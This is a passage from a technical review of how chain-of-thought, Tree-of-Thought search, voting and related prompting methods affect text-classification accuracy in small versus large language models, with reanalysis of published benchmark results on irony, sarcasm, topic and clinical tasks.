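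A small model may find the one-prompt imitation harder than real search. In real search, a program keeps track of the branches and prompts the model for one short thought or rating at a time. The imitation requires the model to keep three speakers apart, check their steps, bring them into agreement and finish with a readable label.

Some guides blur the distinction. A page on prompting from NIOO-KNAW, the Netherlands Institute of Ecology, cites the rise from 4% to 74% in the Game of 24 and then recommends Hulbert's prompt as a simplified version that needs no code. But the 74% came from a program that called GPT-4 many times per puzzle and discarded most of its output. A copy of the *Prompt Engineering Guide* hosted by blob42 distinguishes the methods. It also describes a search by Long (2023), in which a separately trained controller decides when and how far to backtrack. The expert panels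 that raised F1 for two of the three small models in the dementia study used Hulbert-style prompts.

### StyleBench: expert panels across model sizes

*StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) tested five reasoning styles on 15 open-weight models of 270 million to 120 billion parameters. The styles were chain-of-thought, Tree-of-Thought, Algorithm-of-Thought (reason forward, then check backward), and two that call for very short notes, Sketch-of-Thought and Chain-of-Draft. The tasks were school math (GSM8K), competition math (AIME), the Game of 24, and two multiple-choice tests: CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five options) and LogiQA (logic questions with four). Each model answered 500 prompts for each style and task, once per prompt, at temperature 0.

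StyleBench's Tree-of-Thought prompt told the model to imagine three experts who reason step by step, check each other's work and agree on an answer, so the benchmark tests a simulated expert panel rather than search. It also has no direct-prompting baseline, so its results can't show whether either method improves on asking for the label alone.

The table shows average accuracy in percent with chain-of-thought, then with the expert panel, taken from the charts in Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025). The two multiple-choice tests come first because they are closest to classification.

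| Task | Under 5 billion (6 models) | 5 to 15 billion (4 models) | Over 15 billion (5 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 38.1 → 28.9 | 61.9 → 36.7 | 77.6 → 67.2 |
| LogiQA | 17.0 → 14.4 | 23.0 → 20.4 | 34.9 → 34.9 |
| GSM8K | 53.6 → 37.8 | 61.4 → 52.9 | 83.2 → 73.0 |
| AIME | 4.2 → 4.2 | 7.2 → 6.9 | 23.0 → 30.3 |
| Game of 24 | 4.2 → 3.6 | 4.5 → 4.3 | 30.9 → 35.1 |

The ten models in the first two groups have at most about 9 billion parameters, so all are small by the definition used here. Switching from chain-of-thought to the panel lowered their average accuracy by 15.6 points on CommonsenseQA and 2.6 on LogiQA. The five large models lost an average of 10.4 points on CommonsenseQA and none on LogiQA. On the tasks most like classification, the panel did no better than plain chain-of-thought at any size, and small models lost more on average.

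The CommonsenseQA average combines very different results across models. Gemma 2 9B fell from 61.6% to 14.2%, while Qwen 7B lost only 1.2 points. Lack of knowledge can't explain Gemma's drop, because the model scored 80.1% with Sketch-of-Thought. Its panel score of 14.2% is below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of its outputs contained no label the parser could read.

A length limit may be the reason, because the researchers cut outputs off at 512 tokens on both multiple-choice tests and GSM8K. In one printed CommonsenseQA example, the panel's answer is 1,912 characters long, compared with 1,192 for chain-of-thought. At roughly four characters per token, the panel's answer takes about 480 tokens, so a slightly longer discussion would have been cut off before the label. AIME and the Game of 24, where the panel helped the large models, had a limit of 2,048 tokens. Guo,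 Gu and colleagues conclude that branching helps large models with open-ended problems, but the higher limit on those problems could account for part of the pattern.

Unreadable answers also make some of the small models' gains meaningless. On LogiQA, Mistral 7B rose from 4.4% to 13.8% with the panel, but guessing would give 25%. Three of the ten small models improved on CommonsenseQA, but all three still scored below 20%.

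The sample outputs show other ways small models failed. On an AIME problem about a book with one page number counted twice, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model concluded that the book had 60 pages, then answered that the repeated page was number 156. Asked to make 24 from 3, 3, 12 and 12, Llama 3 8B answered 12 + 12, which leaves out both 3s. Its numbered steps had little to do with that answer. Both models stopped well before the length limit, so Guo, Gu and colleagues describe such answers as guesses and attribute them to weak reasoning rather than a lack of space. But that evidence comes from the two tasks with the generous limit and doesn't rule out truncation on the multiple-choice tests.

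Small models also often ignored the required format. They put labels in angle brackets instead of the requested box, or repeated themselves until the output ended. On one Game of 24 puzzle, Qwen 7B fell into a loop with all five styles. The scoring of that puzzle is unreliable, though, because it counts four answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as correct for declaring the puzzle unsolvable, although the 72-billion-parameter model solved it.

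Their discussion of CommonsenseQA has a similar problem. They give the best result for small and medium models as just over 6% and the worst for large models as just over 30%. Those numbers match the Game of 24 charts. On CommonsenseQA, the medium models averaged 61.9% with chain-of-thought. The claim that smaller models fail at commonsense questions whatever the prompt appears to rest on this mix-up.

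The short styles did better on LogiQA. Sketch-of-Thought averaged 23.5%, 35.5% and 43.4% for the three size groups, higher than the panel or chain-of-thought in each group. But the prompts for both short styles included solved examples, which the panel and chain-of-thought prompts lacked. The examples may have helped mainly by teaching the answer format.

In the 2026 revision, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose a style for each question. When they trained it on examples of good choices, it averaged 53.3% over the five tasks, slightly below the 54.0% from always using Chain-of-Draft. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised the average to 58.8%. That training may also have made the model better at the tasks, so the gain isn't clearly due to better choices of style. Among the fixed styles, the expert panel had the lowest average, 47.8%.

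### Which part of a search needs the larger model?

In a real search, a proposer writes candidate thoughts and an evaluator scores them. The two can be different models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, varied the size of each separately on the Game of 24 and on Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which the solver uses three characters' statements to work out which are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The table gives success rates in percent for Llama 3 models on the Game of 24 and Llama 3.1 models on Knights and Knaves.

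| Puzzle and proposer | Direct prompting | Chain-of-thought | Search, 8B evaluator | Search, 70B evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, 8B | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Game of 24, 70B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 33.4 | 33.8 |
| Knights and Knaves, 8B | 17.6 | 17.7 | 20.5 | 21.3 |
| Knights and Knaves, 70B | 39.9 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model as evaluator, replacing the 8-billion proposer with the 70-billion one raised success on the Game of 24 from 1.3% to 33.4%. Replacing the small evaluator with the large one never added a full point. When one model filled both roles, real search helped the larger model more on both puzzles tested. In Knights and Knaves, it improved on direct prompting by 2.9 points for the small model and 12.1 for the large one. In the Game of 24, the small model lost 1.0 point and the large one gained 30.3.

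An evaluator can still be too small. With the 70-billion-parameter proposer, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma evaluator reached only 10.8% on the Game of 24, about the same as chain-of-thought without search. Chen, Wang and colleagues recommend pairing a large proposer with a small evaluator to save computation. This doesn't help someone who chose a small model for privacy or lack of memory, because the large proposer would have to read the text. Such a user might try a small local proposer with a small evaluator, but that combination gained little or nothing.

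*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) used a 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama as the proposer throughout and varied the evaluator. The model wrote programs to solve GSM8K problems or queries to answer questions from a database. The researchers first simulated evaluators of different accuracy by checking programs against the known answers and reversing some of the scores. They compared tree search with re-ranking, which samples several complete answers and returns the one that the evaluator scores highest. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was 80% accurate or less, and did better only when accuracy reached about 90%.

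Small models can struggle to score programs well enough to guide a search, even though Yao and colleagues had written that the scores need not be perfect. Shown a right and a wrong program for a GSM8K problem, CodeLlama 7B gave the right one the higher score 48.6% of the time, no better than chance. The figure was 62.2% for the 13-billion version, 72.1% for GPT-3.5 and 93.8% for GPT-4. On Spider, one of the database tests, with the 13-billion model both generating and evaluating programs, search reached 55.5% and re-ranking 57.5%, while a single answer without any evaluator reached 62.3%. When a wrong partial program received a high score, the search continued from it and hardly explored the alternatives. Search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as re-ranking.

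The two studies differ on whether bigger models make better evaluators. In the first, Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters performed almost equally well, while in the second, accuracy rose sharply from CodeLlama 7B to GPT-4. Training may explain some of that rise, since the second study compared models from different makers, and judging a program may take more skill than rejecting an impossible sum. Neither study tested evaluators on ordinary text classification, so the minimum model size for evaluating that task is unknown.

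Later work has mostly moved to Monte Carlo tree search, which completes a partial solution several times and uses the outcomes to decide where to search next. In their survey, Wei, Zhang and colleagues report gains of 10% to 40% over a single answer in fields such as math and programming, where a checker or a test can confirm the result. They recommend re-ranking or a small self-consistency vote instead of search when the evaluator's scores correlate weakly with correctness, when a problem is short or easy, or when scoring uses most of the computation. Much of text classification meets at least one of these conditions.

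### Can a single label have partial solutions?

In the Game of 24, the model can check after each equation, such as 13 − 9 = 4, whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. There are also far too many combinations to list in one answer. A choice between *ironic* and *not ironic* has only two options, which the program can list without a search, and it has no intermediate state to evaluate separately from the answer. To rate the thought "the writer is annoyed about the trains" as promising, the model must already estimate how likely the message is to be ironic. If that estimate is reliable, the model could have given the label directly.

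Search is more likely to help if the branches are competing readings of the text. For the invented message about the third cancelled train, one reading could be that the writer sincerely enjoys a quiet platform, and the other that the praise is sarcastic. The evaluator would then compare how well each reading accounts for the cancellations. With chain-of-thought, a poor first sentence can decide the label, and this comparison could prevent that.

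Knights and Knaves gives this idea some support, since both Llama models improved with search there. Each character receives one of two labels, and a branch can start from the assumption that one of them is a knight and follow the consequences. But a false assumption in that puzzle eventually produces a contradiction, because every statement must be true or false, whereas a wrong reading of a tweet rarely contradicts anything. For example, the sincere reading of the train message is strange but possible.

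With two labels, a search over readings also reverses the usual difficulty. The program can request an argument for each label, so the right label is always among the candidates and the proposer can't miss it. Everything then depends on the evaluator. If the model picks the right label directly with probability $p$, and prefers the argument for the right label with probability $q$, the gain is

$$G = q - p$$

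The extra calls help only if the model compares written arguments better than it judges the text itself. That is doubtful. A model can justify a wrong label, as Ye and Durrett found, so the evaluator may have to choose between two persuasive arguments. If the same model writes and compares the arguments, its label bias can affect the comparison too. In experiments by Chen, White and colleagues, running programs to see whether they crashed raised evaluator accuracy by up to 30 points, but there is no equivalent test for a label.

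In some newer methods, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues call "terminal-state" designs, each point in the tree is a complete answer rather than a partial solution, and each branch is a rewritten version of it. A classifier could work this way by drafting a label with a reason, criticizing it and trying again. This gets around the objection that a label has no intermediate steps, but the program still needs a reliable score to determine whether the second draft is better than the first.

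Search suits classification better when the decision has several stages. An agency that screens documents for release might first decide which exemption could apply, then check its conditions one by one. A long list of labels might divide into broad categories, each with its own subcategories. In either case, a wrong first choice would spoil every later step, but later evidence could expose the mistake and backtracking could correct it.

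For a plain two-label task, a fair test would need only three calls per text: one to argue for each label and one to compare the arguments. The right baselines are direct prompting and a three-way vote, which also uses three calls. Running all three conditions on small and large models from one family would show whether comparing arguments helps and at what model size it starts to help. None of the search experiments described above included such a test.

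## Seven prompting strategies on five text-classification datasets

Guo and colleagues tested Tree-of-Thought search and six other prompting strategies on five text-classification datasets. Their benchmark, TextReasoningBench, is the most direct test of this report's question because small and large models received the same prompts and texts. On average, small models gained more than large ones from chain-of-thought and from voting. Most of that advantage comes from two datasets on irony and sarcasm, where two of the small models started with a strong label bias.

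### Models, datasets and prompts

The four smaller models are the open-weight Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and the commercial GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's size, but leaving it out would not change the sign of any small-model average in the tables below. The five large models are GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Labels | Test texts |
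|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Topic of a news item | 4 | 7,600 listed |
| TREC-QC | Kind of answer a question calls for | 6 | 500 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 2 | 872 |
| SemEval-2018 | Whether a tweet is ironic | 2 | 784 |
| iSarcasmEval | Whether a tweet is sarcastic | 2 | 1,400 |

The researchers list 7,600 items for AG News but also call the set a subset. The accuracies they report without a spread between runs are all multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with a subset of 500 items.

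All the main experiments were zero-shot. Each prompt contained the text, the label set, an instruction to choose exactly one label and the required answer format. Besides direct prompting, chain-of-thought, voting and Tree-of-Thought, the benchmark includes three less familiar methods. Graph-of-Thought is a search that can also merge branches and return to earlier ones. Bagging of cues collects several separate observations about the text, each with a tentative label, and combines the labels. Long chain-of-thought gives the model up to 2,048 tokens to reason and check itself, compared with 512 per call for the other methods. Qwen3-8B was the only small model tested with long chain-of-thought.

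Tree-of-Thought seems to have been run here as a real search rather than as a single prompt that simulates a discussion among experts. With Qwen3-8B, it used almost 18 times as many tokens as a single chain of thought, far more than one short discussion would need.

The researchers set the temperature to 0.9 for every method, including direct prompting. Some of the gain from voting may therefore come from removing randomness in the direct answers, which a user could do without extra computation by setting the temperature to 0.

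Guo and colleagues write that they ran every configuration five times, but some of the scores are inconsistent with that. On the 500 TREC-QC questions, one run's accuracy must be a multiple of 0.2 points, so an average of five runs must be a multiple of 0.04. GPT-4o-mini's direct accuracy of 86.27% is not a multiple of 0.04, though it is consistent with an average of three runs. Many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores have a standard deviation of exactly zero, which is hard to believe for repeated runs at a temperature of 0.9. The reported standard deviations are therefore a poor measure of the uncertainty in the gains.

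### Average gains for small and large models

The next table shows the average change in macro-F1, in points out of 100, when a model switches from direct prompting to each method. The last two columns leave out the irony and sarcasm datasets. The averages are calculated from the scores Guo and colleagues report, with equal weight for each model and dataset.

| Method | Small, all five | Large, all five | Small, three datasets | Large, three datasets |
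|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | +2.5 | +0.5 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| Voting | +4.7 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Tree-of-Thought | −9.0 | −3.8 | −19.8 | −7.0 |
| Graph-of-Thought | −0.1 | −0.1 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Bagging of cues | −1.5 | +0.6 | −1.1 | +0.8 |
| Long chain-of-thought | +12.5 (Qwen3-8B only) | +1.9 | +1.8 (Qwen3-8B only) | +0.6 |

Across all five datasets, small models gained an average of 2.0 points more from chain-of-thought than large models did. The small models varied widely. Qwen3-8B gained 8.1 points on average and Gemma 3 4B gained 7.2, while GPT-4o-mini gained 0.5 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 5.8. The large models varied less, from a loss of 1.4 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to a gain of 3.6 (DeepSeek-V3.2). Treating the nine models as random samples of small and large models gives a standard error of about 3.4 points for the difference, so a different choice of models could easily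 have reversed it. For voting, the difference is 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.1.

The choice of datasets matters as much as the choice of models. This is the average change from chain-of-thought on each one:

| Dataset | Small models | Large models | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | +3.5 | +0.8 | +2.7 |
| TREC-QC | −6.1 | +1.0 | −7.1 |
| SST-2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
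| SemEval-2018 (irony) | +8.2 | −0.4 | +8.6 |
| iSarcasmEval (sarcasm) | +7.5 | +1.3 | +6.2 |

When the irony and sarcasm datasets are excluded, chain-of-thought helped large models slightly and harmed small ones on average, the opposite of the overall result. This reversal is also weak, because it depends on TREC-QC alone. On AG News the small models still gained more, and on SST-2 the two groups hardly differed. The result also depends on the metric. On TREC-QC, the small models lost 6.1 points of macro-F1 but only 2.8 points of accuracy, probably because errors in rare categories count for more in macro-F1. Measured by accuracy, the two groups hardly differed across the three datasets, with average changes of +0.1 points for small models and +0.3 for large ones.

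Some of the TREC-QC errors look like disagreements about what the labels mean. The dataset labels the question "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as *human*. One model chose that label when prompted directly, but switched to *description* after a chain of thought. Someone who asks this question probably wants a description, so the reasoning was sensible, but the answer was counted as wrong. A model can't deduce this kind of convention from the question, but it can learn it from examples.

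A smaller experiment supports that explanation. Guo and colleagues added four demonstrations to the prompts of Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.2. On TREC-QC, Qwen3-8B's score with chain-of-thought rose from 76.0 to 85.9, while its direct score fell from 81.8 to 78.3, so the effect of reasoning changed from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 7.6. On AG News, the effect changed from a gain of 5.6 points to a loss of 1.1, because the examples raised the direct score by almost 8 points and the chain-of-thought score by only 1. With the examples, Qwen3-8B still gained 17.5 points from reasoning on irony and 20.8 on sarcasm.

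### Label bias on irony and sarcasm

Qwen3-8B made the largest gains in the benchmark. With Tree-of-Thought, its macro-F1 rose from 44.0 to 78.7 on irony and from 32.0 to 67.7 on sarcasm. The starting scores are very low for tasks with two labels. Knowing how many texts in each test set have each label helps in judging these scores.

*SemEval-2018 Task 3* (Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste, 2018), the source of the irony set, collected tweets tagged #irony, #sarcasm or #not and had three linguistics students check whether each was really ironic. It also added ordinary tweets from the same users. The test set has 311 ironic tweets and 473 others. In the sarcasm set, from *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022), the labels come from the people who wrote the texts. The English test set has 200 sarcastic texts and 1,200 others.

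| | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Always "not ironic" or "not sarcastic": accuracy | 60.3 | 85.7 |
| Same rule: macro-F1 | 37.6 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct: accuracy | 49.1 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct: macro-F1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Tree-of-Thought: macro-F1 | 78.7 | 67.7 |

On the sarcasm dataset, labeling every tweet "not sarcastic" would score 14 macro-F1 points higher than Qwen3-8B with direct prompting. It would also be more accurate than all but two combinations of model and method in the benchmark, both with GPT-5.2.

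An accuracy that far below the majority rule suggests that the model answered "sarcastic" much too often, and the published scores make it possible to estimate how often. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the numbers of right answers in the two classes, and $E$ the number of wrong answers. If every output contains a readable label, each error is a miss for one class and a false alarm for the other, so $E$ appears in both F1 scores:

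$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2T_1}{2T_1+E} + \frac{2T_2}{2T_2+E}\right)$$

Accuracy gives $E$ and the sum of $T_1$ and $T_2$. Macro-F1 then determines how the correct answers divide between the classes. The counts below for the sarcasm set are estimated this way, and they are approximate because the reported scores are rounded averages over runs.

| Model | Share labeled sarcastic, direct → chain-of-thought | Sarcastic tweets found (of 200) | Others wrongly labeled (of 1,200) | Change in macro-F1 |
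|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% → 57% | 190 → 190 | 615 → 610 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86% → 63% | 200 → 190 | 1,000 → 685 | +18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% → 57% | 95 → 190 | 210 → 605 | −9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% → 51% | 195 → 170 | 950 → 550 | +21.0 |

Only 14% of the tweets are sarcastic, but with chain-of-thought, all four models labeled between 51% and 63% of them sarcastic, regardless of how often they had used the label before. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B had used it even more often, so the change improved their scores substantially. Chain-of-thought greatly lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, which had started near the true share.

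Llama's lower score doesn't mean it got worse at telling the two kinds of tweet apart. With chain-of-thought, it found about 190 of the 200 sarcastic tweets instead of 95, and the share of tweets it labeled correctly, averaged over the two classes, rose from about 65% to 73%. Macro-F1 fell because so few tweets in the set are sarcastic that the extra false alarms far outnumbered the extra sarcastic tweets found. On a set with equal numbers of each kind, the same change would have raised macro-F1.

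With Tree-of-Thought, Qwen3-8B labeled only about 23% of the tweets sarcastic. It found fewer of the sarcastic ones, about 125, but mislabeled only about 200 of the others. Some of the 36-point gain could come from using the label less often. A program that labeled a random 23% of the tweets sarcastic would score about 49, 17 points above the model's direct prompt, so nearly half of the gain requires no understanding of sarcasm. On the irony set, where Qwen3-8B's share of ironic labels fell from about 90% to 45%, using the label less often would account for 6 of the 35 points by the same calculation.

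These are minimum figures, because the model already distinguished the two kinds of tweet to some extent with direct prompting, and correcting its bias alone would therefore have raised its score above random guessing. The rest of the gain could come from better judgment or from ability that the bias had hidden. To separate the two, a researcher could adjust the label probabilities of the direct prompt, as Ye and Durrett did for InstructGPT, and compare reasoning with that corrected baseline. Without such a test, the gains on irony and sarcasm are weak evidence that reasoning improves a small model's understanding.

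The four-shot experiment supports the same conclusion. With direct prompting, the examples lowered the share of texts that Qwen3-8B labeled ironic from about 90% to 77%, and its macro-F1 rose by 16.6 points without any written reasoning.

Small models aren't the only ones that overpredict sarcasm. In *SarcasmBench* (2024), GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all misclassified the plain statement "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" as sarcastic. "Love" followed by something negative is a common sarcastic pattern, and a model that relies on it will also misclassify sincere complaints and odd phrasings.

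Hashtags may also have skewed the irony results. Van Hee and colleagues removed #irony, #sarcasm and #not from the tweets before releasing the data, because these tags give away the answer. But an ironic tweet that Guo and colleagues print as an example still ends in "#not #stickoutlikeasorethumb". If their copy of the data kept the tags, reasoning may have helped partly by making the model use them, and that gain would not carry over to tweets without tags.

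### Do large models gain more reliably?

Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves scores more reliably for large models than for small ones. Small models could still gain more on average.

The results support the conclusion in one respect. Chain-of-thought lowered macro-F1 by more than 5 points in 5 of the 20 combinations of small model and dataset, and in none of the 25 combinations with a large model. The worst loss was 11.4 points for a small model (Llama 3.1 8B on TREC-QC) and 4.6 for a large one (Gemini 2.5 Flash on irony). Voting's worst losses were smaller, at 7.0 points for a small model and 2.0 for a large one.

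However, large models were only slightly more likely to improve. Chain-of-thought raised the score in 11 of 20 cases for small models and 15 of 25 for large ones, and many of the large models' gains were less than one point. Voting raised the score in 13 of 20 cases for small models and 18 of 25 for large ones. So the large models' main advantage was that their scores fell less when a method made them worse.

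The researchers' strongest claim is that long chain-of-thought is effective only in large models, but their comparison uses different baselines. They report that it raised average accuracy from 78.61% to 83.95% in DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 80.12% to 85.62% in Kimi K2, but only from 80.44% to 80.70% in Qwen3-8B. The starting scores for the two large models are from direct prompting, while Qwen3-8B's is from voting. Qwen3-8B averaged 66.4% with direct prompting, so long chain-of-thought raised its accuracy by 14.3 points, more than twice the gain of either large model.

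Most of this again comes from the irony and sarcasm datasets. On the other three datasets, long chain-of-thought raised macro-F1 by 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B and by an average of 0.6 for the large models. Two of the five large models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max, lost about a point each over all five datasets. Qwen3-8B was the only small model tested, so the data can't show that long reasoning requires a large model, and its result is evidence against that.

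Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Max come from the same developer, so they allow a slightly cleaner comparison. Chain-of-thought raised the small model's macro-F1 by 8.1 points and the large one's by 0.1. When irony and sarcasm are excluded, it lowered the small model's score by 0.8 points and raised the large one's by 0.6. The two groups as a whole show the same pattern.

### Why Tree-of-Thought failed on topics and questions

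Tree-of-Thought lowered scores most on the datasets that need the least interpretation. GPT-4o-mini fell from 82.8 to 48.0 on AG News and from 85.4 to 53.5 on TREC-QC, and Gemma 3 4B lost about 35 points on each. Among the large models, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 16 and 15 points, while GPT-5.2 changed by less than a point. The clearest difference between the two groups in the benchmark was on the three datasets without irony or sarcasm, where Tree-of-Thought lowered the small models' scores by 12.8 points more than the large models', with a standard error of about 4.6.

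A reasoning prompt can lower the score by leading the model to a wrong label or by leaving no label for the parser to read. The second failure can be severe in a small model. In *Stance Detection*, Burnham (2023) had three models judge whether 2,135 tweets and sentences from congressional newsletters supported Donald Trump. The chain-of-thought prompt required the answer in a fixed template. GPT-4 followed the template every time and GPT-3.5 followed it 98.8% of the time, but the open-weight Zephyr 7B never did. With a direct prompt, Zephyr had reached 79% accuracy, close to GPT-3.5's 81%. Burnham gave Zephyr no score for chain-of-thought, but counting its unreadable answers as wrong would have put its accuracy at zero.

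The scores on two-label datasets in TextReasoningBench give some evidence about missing labels. In the formula above, macro-F1 is highest when the correct answers are split equally between the classes, and it then equals accuracy, so it can't exceed accuracy if every answer is readable. With unreadable answers, it can, because each one counts as a miss for one class but not as a false alarm for the other.

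Macro-F1 exceeds accuracy in several results. With direct prompting on SST-2, Qwen3-8B has an accuracy of 92.1% and a macro-F1 of 92.9, which implies that about 2% of its answers were unreadable if they were spread evenly over the two classes. GPT-5.2 has a similar gap, so occasional missing labels were not limited to small models.

The same test suggests that missing labels were not the main problem with Tree-of-Thought. On SST-2, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with Tree-of-Thought was 82.2%. If all its errors had been unreadable answers, its macro-F1 would have been about 90. It was 82.0, as expected if nearly all the errors were wrong labels. On AG News, its accuracy fell by 34 points to 49.2%. If unreadable answers spread evenly over the topics had caused the whole drop, its macro-F1 would have been about 59 instead of 48.0. This second estimate is rougher, and neither estimate holds if the parser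 assigned a default label whenever it found none.

The model also gives wrong labels in the printed examples. One AG News item reports that the Indian state of Kerala is setting up wireless internet kiosks. With the direct prompt, the model correctly chose science and technology, but after a tree search it answered *world*. A news item usually touches on several topics, and a search that explores each of them gives the model more chances to choose the wrong one. The researchers call this over-reasoning. It fits the earlier evidence that a search does harm when its evaluator can't reliably rank the branches.

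On SST-2, a flaw in the Tree-of-Thought procedure itself may also have lowered accuracy. With direct prompting, the four small models and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 91% and 94%. With Tree-of-Thought, all five fell to between 82% and 84%. Models that differ this much in size would not normally fall to nearly the same score unless they shared a source of error, such as a rule for choosing the final branch.

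Truncation is a more likely problem for ordinary chain-of-thought, where one cut-off answer leaves no label. Two results are consistent with truncation. Voting restored much of what some small models had lost on TREC-QC, and raised Llama 3.1 8B from 71.5 to 82.9, just above its direct score. If some chains had run out of tokens, the other votes would have supplied the missing label. Qwen3-8B also scored 4.4 points higher on average with the 2,048-token limit than with the 512-token one. But both results could equally come from the ordinary benefits of voting and longer reasoning. The token totals don't show which explanation is right, because they conflict with the stated limit. For chain-of-thought on SST-2, Llama 3.1 8B used about 670 tokens per sentence, more than a single call should have allowed.

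A model that is forced to give a readable label can still give the wrong one. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) describes a test of logit bias, a setting that raises the probability of the label tokens so that the model outputs little else. The setting reduced the number of missing labels in zero-shot sarcasm detection, but accuracy stayed low, and GPT-4 did worse with it. In Burnham's test, logit bias raised GPT-4's accuracy from 89% to 90% and did not change the accuracy of GPT-3.5 or Zephyr 7B. Researchers can use the setting to see how much of a low score comes from the answer format, if the model's developer offers it.

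### Tokens per point gained

Guo and colleagues report that many reasoning methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as direct prompting, and some used more. With Kimi K2, Tree-of-Thought used about 190 times as many and lowered the average macro-F1 by 4 points.

The table below compares token use, averaged over the five test sets, with the change in macro-F1. The last column shows the extra tokens for an average test set divided by the points gained.

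| Model and method | Tokens, as a multiple of direct prompting | Change in macro-F1 | Extra tokens per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chain-of-thought | 1.7 | +8.1 | 6,400 |
| Qwen3-8B, voting | 8.1 | +12.2 | 42,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, Tree-of-Thought | 30 | +3.6 | 587,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chain-of-thought | 18 | −5.8 | no gain |
| GPT-5.2, chain-of-thought | 2.1 | −0.2 | no gain |
| GPT-5.2, voting | 13 | +0.4 | 2.4 million |
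| GPT-5.2, long chain-of-thought | 3.7 | +1.7 | 131,000 |

Qwen3-8B needed far fewer tokens than GPT-5.2 for each point gained, mainly because its starting scores on irony and sarcasm were so low. The figure of 1.7 also understates how many more tokens chain-of-thought usually used. On SST-2 and irony, Qwen3-8B's direct answers used about 180 tokens per text, which suggests that it often wrote out reasons without being prompted. On the other three datasets, its direct answers were much shorter, and chain-of-thought used 3.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens.

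The multiples for several other models probably overstate the increase in total token use. The researchers define token use as input plus output, but Llama 3.1 8B's total for direct prompting on SST-2 is only about 31 tokens per sentence. The instruction and the sentence alone should take about twice that, so the count apparently leaves out the input. Every method includes the text in its input at least once, so counting input would reduce the multiple for a single chain of thought.

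Guo and colleagues also divide macro-F1 by total tokens to measure efficiency. Direct prompting was the most efficient in all 25 cases with large models and 18 of 20 with small ones. But the measure strongly favors short answers. A model that always answered "not sarcastic" would score well because its macro-F1 of 46.2 would take only a few tokens per tweet. The number of extra tokens per point gained is more useful for deciding whether a better label is worth the added computation.

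In Burnham's study, the cost of using GPT-4 rose from $12.52 to $38.62 when it wrote out its reasoning, while accuracy fell from 89% to 87%. For GPT-3.5, the cost rose from $0.68 to $1.26 and accuracy fell from 81% to 77%.

For a user who must run a small model locally, the main drawback of reasoning is the extra time it takes, which may sometimes be worthwhile. With voting, Qwen3-8B reached an average macro-F1 of 78.0, slightly above the 76.8 of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 with direct prompting. But adding four labeled examples to the direct prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.4 points without any written reasoning, compared with 8.1 points from chain-of-thought. Using examples and chain-of-thought together raised it by 15.2 points to 81.0, which is higher than voting achieved and requires only one reasoned answer per text.

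## Clinical text: 95 models on 87 tasks

Guo and colleagues tested nine models on five datasets. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 clinical text tasks, and chain-of-thought lowered the average score of 82 of the models. They emphasize that weaker models lost more, but small models lost less than large ones on average. Both can be true because the researchers measured a model's strength by its direct-prompting score, which often doesn't match its parameter count.

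### Tasks and prompts

The 87 tasks come from *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that many of the same researchers had built. *BRIDGE* draws on 59 collections of health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The eight task types are text classification (such as predicting a diagnosis), inference between two passages, semantic similarity, medical coding, two kinds of information extraction, question answering and summarization. The open-weight models ranged from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters.

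Each model received two prompts per task, both without demonstrations. The direct prompt required a fixed answer format and forbade any explanation. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to work step by step and give a detailed analysis before the result.

The overall score is a plain average over the 87 tasks, but the tasks use different measures: accuracy where the model picks a label, F1 for extraction, and word overlap with a reference text for question answering and summarization. A two-point change in the overall score could come from any of these measures.

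### Losses across models

The strongest models also did worse with chain-of-thought. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6 points out of 100, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and GPT-4o lost 3.5. Thirteen models gained between 0.1 and 2.2 points, and ten of those gains were below one point. The three larger gains all came from small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. (The appendix lists 97 models instead of 95, with 83 losses, 13 gains and one unchanged score. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.)

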